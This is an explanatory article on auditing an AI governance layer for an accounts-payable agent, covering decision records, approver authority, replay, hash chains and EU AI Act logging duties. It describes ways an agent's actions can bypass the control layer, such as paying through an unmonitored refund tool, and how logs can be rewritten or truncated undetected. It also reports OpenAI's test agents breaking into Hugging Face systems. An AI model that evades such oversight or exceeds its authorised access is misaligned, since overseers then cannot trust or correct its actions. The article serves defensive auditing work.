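Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays the $30,000 invoice in October, and in December the company discovers that the supplier is fake. The log contains an `escalate`, an approval and a payment. An auditor has to work out whether the payment broke a rule and, if it did, who or what failed.

### Four questions about one payment

| Question | Answer in this case | Evidence |
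|---|---|---|
| What did the policy permit? | The payment, but only after a person approved it | The exact policy in force that day and the facts it used, such as the supplier's age |
| What did the layer decide? | `escalate`, then release after the approval | The decision record |
| What did the host execute? | One payment of $30,000 | The payment service's own record |
| Who had authority to permit it? | Not the deputy who approved it, whose limit is $20,000 | The approval and the company's list of who may approve what |

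The layer and the host both worked as designed, but nobody with the necessary authority approved the payment. An auditor couldn't discover this from a log that contains only the word "approved".

The layer's decision can also differ from what the policy requires and from what the host does. A bug can make the layer return `ok` where the policy requires `escalate`, and a host in advisory mode can make a payment that the layer refused.

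Authority also matters when someone changes the policy. In the earlier example, a regional finance office raised the tripwire's limit to $250,000, so the $30,000 payment no longer required review. A layer that let the payment through would have followed the new policy correctly, and the auditor would then have to ask who allowed the office to change the limit.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that ordinary logs typically contain entries such as "payment executed" without a clear link to the approval behind them. They propose four types of record, joined by a shared identifier:

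| Record type | What it covers | Example for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals | The deputy approves the request |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The agent calls the payment service |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another | The agent asks a second agent to pay |
| Authorization transition | Each change in what the agent may do | The approval takes effect, then expires |

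An auditor can read the authorization transitions to find out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, including whether an approval had expired before the host paid. But the draft's example transition grants broad permission to write to a calendar. A payment approval in the same form would let the agent make payments in general, so the company would have to specify the invoice, account and amount.

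None of the four types records how a governance layer evaluated an action, so the company still needs its own decision records. The proposal is also at an early stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on the subject, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. The September version of the architecture is an individual draft.

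### Building a decision record

In ACGP, the record of an evaluation is a message called `EVAL`. For the $30,000 payment, it could contain the following, with invented values and without the five separate quality scores:

```
trace_id: tr-5521
blueprint_id: accounts_payable@3.2
resolved_blueprint_digest: sha256:9c1e...
governance_tier: GT-2
ctq_score: 0.6900
risk_score: 0.3100
tripwires_triggered: [new_supplier_large_payment]
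intervention: escalate
review_required: false
flagged: false
trust_debt: { pre: 0.0, delta: 1.0, post: 1.0,
              thresholds_crossed: [], provider_id: acgp.core.default@1 }
runtime_posture: normal
```

- **`trace_id`** links the evaluation to the trace, the separate message that describes the proposed action.
- **`blueprint_id`** names the policy, and **`resolved_blueprint_digest`** identifies its exact contents. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it.
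- **`governance_tier`** determines the default thresholds.
- **`ctq_score`** and **`risk_score`** are the quality score and its shortfall from 1. In GT-2, a risk of 0.31 leads to a `nudge`.
- **`tripwires_triggered`** explains why the decision was stricter than the score required.
- **`intervention`** is the final decision. If restricted mode changed it, the original may appear in an optional field or nowhere.
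- **`flagged`** and **`review_required`** show whether the layer marked the action for review and whether the agent's tier needs one.
- **`runtime_posture`** and **`trust_debt`** show whether the agent's history affected the decision.

This covers the layer's decision well, but it lacks much of what the auditor needs:

| Missing from `EVAL` | Where ACGP puts it | Difficulty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
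| The agent, the action and its arguments | The trace | The company must keep both messages |
| The time | The envelope around the message | A company that stores only the contents loses it |
| The enforcement mode | The message that opens the session, or a later update | The auditor has to find the right message |
| The execution result | A later trace, if the host sends one | A trace does not have to include a result |
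| The reviewer and the outcome | A separate record, `HITL_RESULT` | It has no field for the reviewer's authority |

The mode that applied to a decision is harder to find than it should be. A trace includes a session identifier, but the example opening message in ACGP's *Messages & Wire Protocol* (2026) does not, so an auditor may have to match the two by recipient and time. An update that doesn't mention the mode leaves it unchanged. Updates don't affect evaluations already in progress, so a decision issued just after a change of mode may have been made under the old one. Copying the mode into every decision record avoids these problems.

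The payment service is the best source for the execution result. The host can report that it sent $30,000, but only the service can confirm what it received and which account it paid. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want services to record each request as they received it, independently of what the agent reports.

`HITL_RESULT` records the reviewer, outcome, reason and time. Its `trace_id` ties it to one proposed action, which suggests the approval covers only that action, but the record has no field for an expiry date or a number of uses. The Governance Steward must issue either a final decision or a signed `HITL_RESULT` before the deadline. Read literally, this allows a final `ok` without a `HITL_RESULT`, leaving no record of who approved the action. If the reviewer approves the payment with changes, the final decision is `nudge`, so anyone counting human approvals from decisions alone would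 miss it.

ACGP does not allow a second official outcome record to compete with `EVAL`, but a company can keep an internal record that refers to it:

```
eval: tr-5521
agent_id: ap-agent-01
action: { tool: pay_invoice, invoice: INV-1187, supplier: S-2041,
          account_ending: 4471, amount: 30000, currency: USD }
facts_used: { supplier_age_days: 1 }
evaluated_at: 2026-10-08T09:14:03Z
mode: active
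approval:
  reviewer: deputy-finance
  reviewer_limit: 20000
  covers: this action, one payment
  decided_at: 2026-10-08T15:40:10Z
  expires: 2026-10-09T17:00:00Z
execution:
  status: confirmed
  source: payment service
  reference: PS-88213
  account_ending: 4471
  amount: 30000
  completed_at: 2026-10-08T15:41:22Z
```

The deputy's limit is now next to the amount, so the auditor can see at once that the amount exceeds it. The host could have made the same comparison and refused to pay. The limit shown should be the one in the company's list of approvers on the day of the approval, because someone may raise it later.

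Software can check much of such a record. Mih gives an example with two records, one granting permission and one describing the action. The action record must include the digest of the permission record, and both must name the same agent. The permission must also count as "authorized" and the outcome as "executed". A payment that cites the approval for another invoice would fail the digest check. The example does not cover whether the person who granted the permission had the authority to do so, which would require another record and an explicit rule.

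### Auditing a published sample

ACGP includes a sample `EVAL` for a GT-2 agent under the policy `finance_qa@2.1`. The sample's scores and weights give a quality of 0.7240 instead of the printed 0.8035, so the decision should be `nudge` rather than `ok` (see the discussion of thresholds).

The trust debt doesn't add up either. The sample shows an action that the layer allowed and did not flag, but the debt rises from 2.95 to 3.05. Under the default settings, the possible results are:

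| Decision | Flagged | Points added | Debt afterwards | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ok` | No | 0 | 2.95 | Normal |
| `ok` | Yes | 0.10 | 3.05 | Elevated monitoring |
| `nudge` | No | 0.50 | 3.45 | Elevated monitoring |
| `nudge` | Yes | 0.60 | 3.55 | Elevated monitoring |

The sample has the "No" from the first row but the figures from the second. One of ACGP's test vectors has the same three debt figures for an action that the layer did flag, so the most likely explanation is that the sample's flag is wrong.

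An auditor could not be sure of this, because a policy can set its own points. If `finance_qa@2.1` adds 0.10 for every `ok`, the debt is correct. The sample omits the policy digest, which ACGP recommends but does not require, so the auditor would have to trust that the file now called `finance_qa@2.1` is the one the layer used.

The sample `EVAL` record has an inconsistent decision and no firm link to a policy. It also doesn't identify the agent or the action, or show whether the action ran or whether anyone had authority to permit it. The missing fields are in other messages or are optional, so a product could emit equally incomplete records and still conform.

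### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, the auditor runs the stored policy on the stored inputs and checks whether it produces the same intervention. The inputs must be the ones the governance layer had at the time. For example, a supplier added on 7 October is 64 days old by 10 December. If the auditor's software looks up the supplier's age again on that date, the new-supplier tripwire doesn't fire, the risk score gives `nudge`, and the original `escalate` looks like a mistake.

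For the $30,000 payment, a replay needs:

- the full policy, including anything inherited from a parent, and its digest
- the proposed action and the facts the host supplied, such as the supplier's age
- the time of the evaluation
- the agent's tier, the thresholds in force and its trust debt
- the output of every scorer

The auditor needs the policy's digest as well as its name, because someone could edit `accounts_payable@3.2` without changing the version number. The digest lets the auditor detect the edit, but the replay requires a stored copy of the old policy.

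Auditors should compare policy files by their digests rather than their signatures. ACGP requires two files with the same canonical content to have identical signatures, but its signature method, ES256, normally uses a fresh random number for each signature. Signing the same policy twice can therefore produce different signatures that are both valid.

If the layer used a language model as a scorer, the auditor can reuse the stored scores to check whether the layer applied its rules correctly, or run the model again to check whether it still gives the same scores. The new scores may differ because the vendor has updated the model, or because many models choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how servers process requests can change an answer.

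Such a difference can change the decision. In the earlier scoring example, the payment got 0.50 for tool safety, which led to a risk of 0.31 and a `nudge`. If the model gives 0.85 on the second run, the risk falls to 0.24, and a GT-2 agent gets `ok`. The different result doesn't show that anyone altered the record.

ACGP lets a product store either the model's random seed or its temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. A product that stores only the temperature complies, but without the seed, an auditor may be unable to repeat a random choice. The prompt can also be missing from the record. In ACGP's example, the policy refers to a prompt file by its path, so the policy digest doesn't cover the text in the file. A company should store the full prompt or a digest of it with each score.

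In Mih's method, a verifier may use a model's output only as stored data and does not rerun the model, so two verifiers with the same records and rules must reach the same result.

A successful replay shows that the recorded inputs and the policy lead to the recorded decision, but not that the inputs were true or the policy was correct. If someone replaced a score of 0.50 with 0.85 and changed the decision to match, the replay would still succeed. It would also succeed if the policy contained a reversed tripwire, because the replay would apply the same faulty policy.

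### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain makes it harder to change old records unnoticed. ACGP's *Audit & Privacy Controls* (2026) gives each log entry a digest that depends on the entry before it:

```
chain_hash = SHA-256(entry_id || sequence || payload_hash || previous_hash)
```

SHA-256 computes the digest, and `||` means joining the values. `payload_hash` is the digest of the entry's contents, and `previous_hash` links the entry to the one before it.

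Suppose entry 42 records `escalate` for the $30,000 payment, and someone changes it to `ok`. The contents no longer match the entry's `payload_hash`. If that person recalculates the hashes in entry 42, the `previous_hash` in entry 43 no longer matches. Correcting entry 43 breaks the link to entry 44, and so on to the end of the log.

An editor who controls the whole log can change entry 42, recalculate the hashes from there onwards and produce a valid chain. Cutting off the last few entries is easier still, because the remaining chain is valid without any recalculation. To detect either change, the auditor needs a later hash from the original chain, stored somewhere the editor couldn't reach, such as an outside timestamping service. ACGP claims that any auditor with the chain can verify that nobody removed or modified an entry, but this is true only if the auditor also has such a hash, and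 ACGP makes publishing them optional.

Digital signatures make records harder to rewrite because anyone changing them needs the signing key. ACGP requires signed messages from GT-3 upwards. Below that, it only recommends a checksum, which anyone who changes a message can recalculate. An accounts-payable agent in GT-2 could therefore have no signed records.

ACGP's formula also leaves out the entry's timestamp. Suppose an approval expired at 17:00 and the host paid at 17:20. If the neighbouring entries are from 16:50 and 17:30, someone could change the payment's time to 16:58 without breaking the chain or putting the entries out of order. Including the time in the hashed contents would prevent this.

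ACGP lets a company delete personal data by destroying the key that decrypts it. The encrypted entry stays in the chain, which still verifies, and auditors must accept the entry. But nobody can read what the governance layer decided in that entry, for example about a payment. The company should record why it destroyed each key and check whether any erased entries involve disputed payments.

None of these methods shows that the log contains every action. If the agent sends $30,000 through a refund tool that the layer doesn't control, the log has no entry for the payment, but the sequence numbers have no gap and every hash is correct.

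Storage failures can have the same effect. *Audit & Privacy Controls* requires products to save pending records during an outage and write them to the log later. But ACGP's conformance document makes this optional for the Standard profile and states that its own table takes precedence. A conforming product can therefore lose an hour of records and still produce a perfect chain for the rest. ACGP's additional badge for regulated industries requires products to save pending records, so a buyer who needs complete records should ask for that badge.

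Some specifications explicitly promise a complete log. Microsoft's audit specification requires its toolkit to capture every governance-relevant event across its own components, but this doesn't cover actions that never reach those components. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* proposes a "Completeness Invariant", which it describes as a guarantee against selective logging. A layer can partly check its own log for completeness by writing one entry when it receives an action and another when it receives the result. A first entry without a second indicates a missing result, but an action that the host never submitted leaves no entry at all.

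The company therefore needs the comparison with the payment service's records described earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among everyone involved. A bank statement provides some protection because the bank keeps its own record of where the money went.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

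Three articles of the EU AI Act cover logs for high-risk systems:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

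The minimum retention period for these logs is six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial law already requires.

Article 12 requires logs that help people recognise risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. It does not require hash chains, policy digests or replay. It lists specific contents, including who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore meet the general logging duty and still be unable to establish who had authority to approve an action.

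These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles written before the change still give August 2026 for the listed uses.

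A company that uses the same governance layer for an agent that screens job applicants should check its storage settings. ACGP's Standard profile has these retention periods:

| Record | Standard retention | After an action on 8 October 2026, kept until |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and `EVAL` records | 90 days | 6 January 2027 |
| Interventions | 1 year | October 2027 |
| Policy versions | 2 years from the version's own date | Depends on the version |

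Ninety days is about half of the EU minimum. By default, ACGP also keeps personal data for at most 90 days, so the team would have to change that setting too and check that data-protection law allows the change.

The different retention periods can also make the remaining records much less useful. In February 2027, the company would still have the record of its decision about the $30,000 payment, but it could already have deleted the trace showing the supplier and the amount. ACGP's table has no row for the session messages that contain the enforcement mode or for `HITL_RESULT`. A company should keep all the records of one action for the same length of time.

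### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in August as the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The intrusion takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely source |

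OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

These dates show how long discovery took, but not whether a control examined and allowed the agents' requests to outside systems or never received them. If the control allowed the requests, the repair is a better rule, whereas if it never received them, the repair is closing the gap that let requests bypass it. To tell these failures apart, an auditor would need the rules for the test and a decision record for each attempt to reach an outside system.

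Whether the intrusion was authorised doesn't depend on OpenAI's logs. Only Hugging Face could permit access to its own systems, so an internal approval at OpenAI would not have authorised it.

How soon the company discovers a problem with the accounts-payable agent's payments depends largely on how often someone compares the records. If the company matches the payment service's records against its decision records every night, it can find a payment with no decision within a day. This check would not catch the fake supplier, because that payment has both a decision and an approval. The company could catch the deputy's mistake the same night by also comparing each approval with the reviewer's limit.
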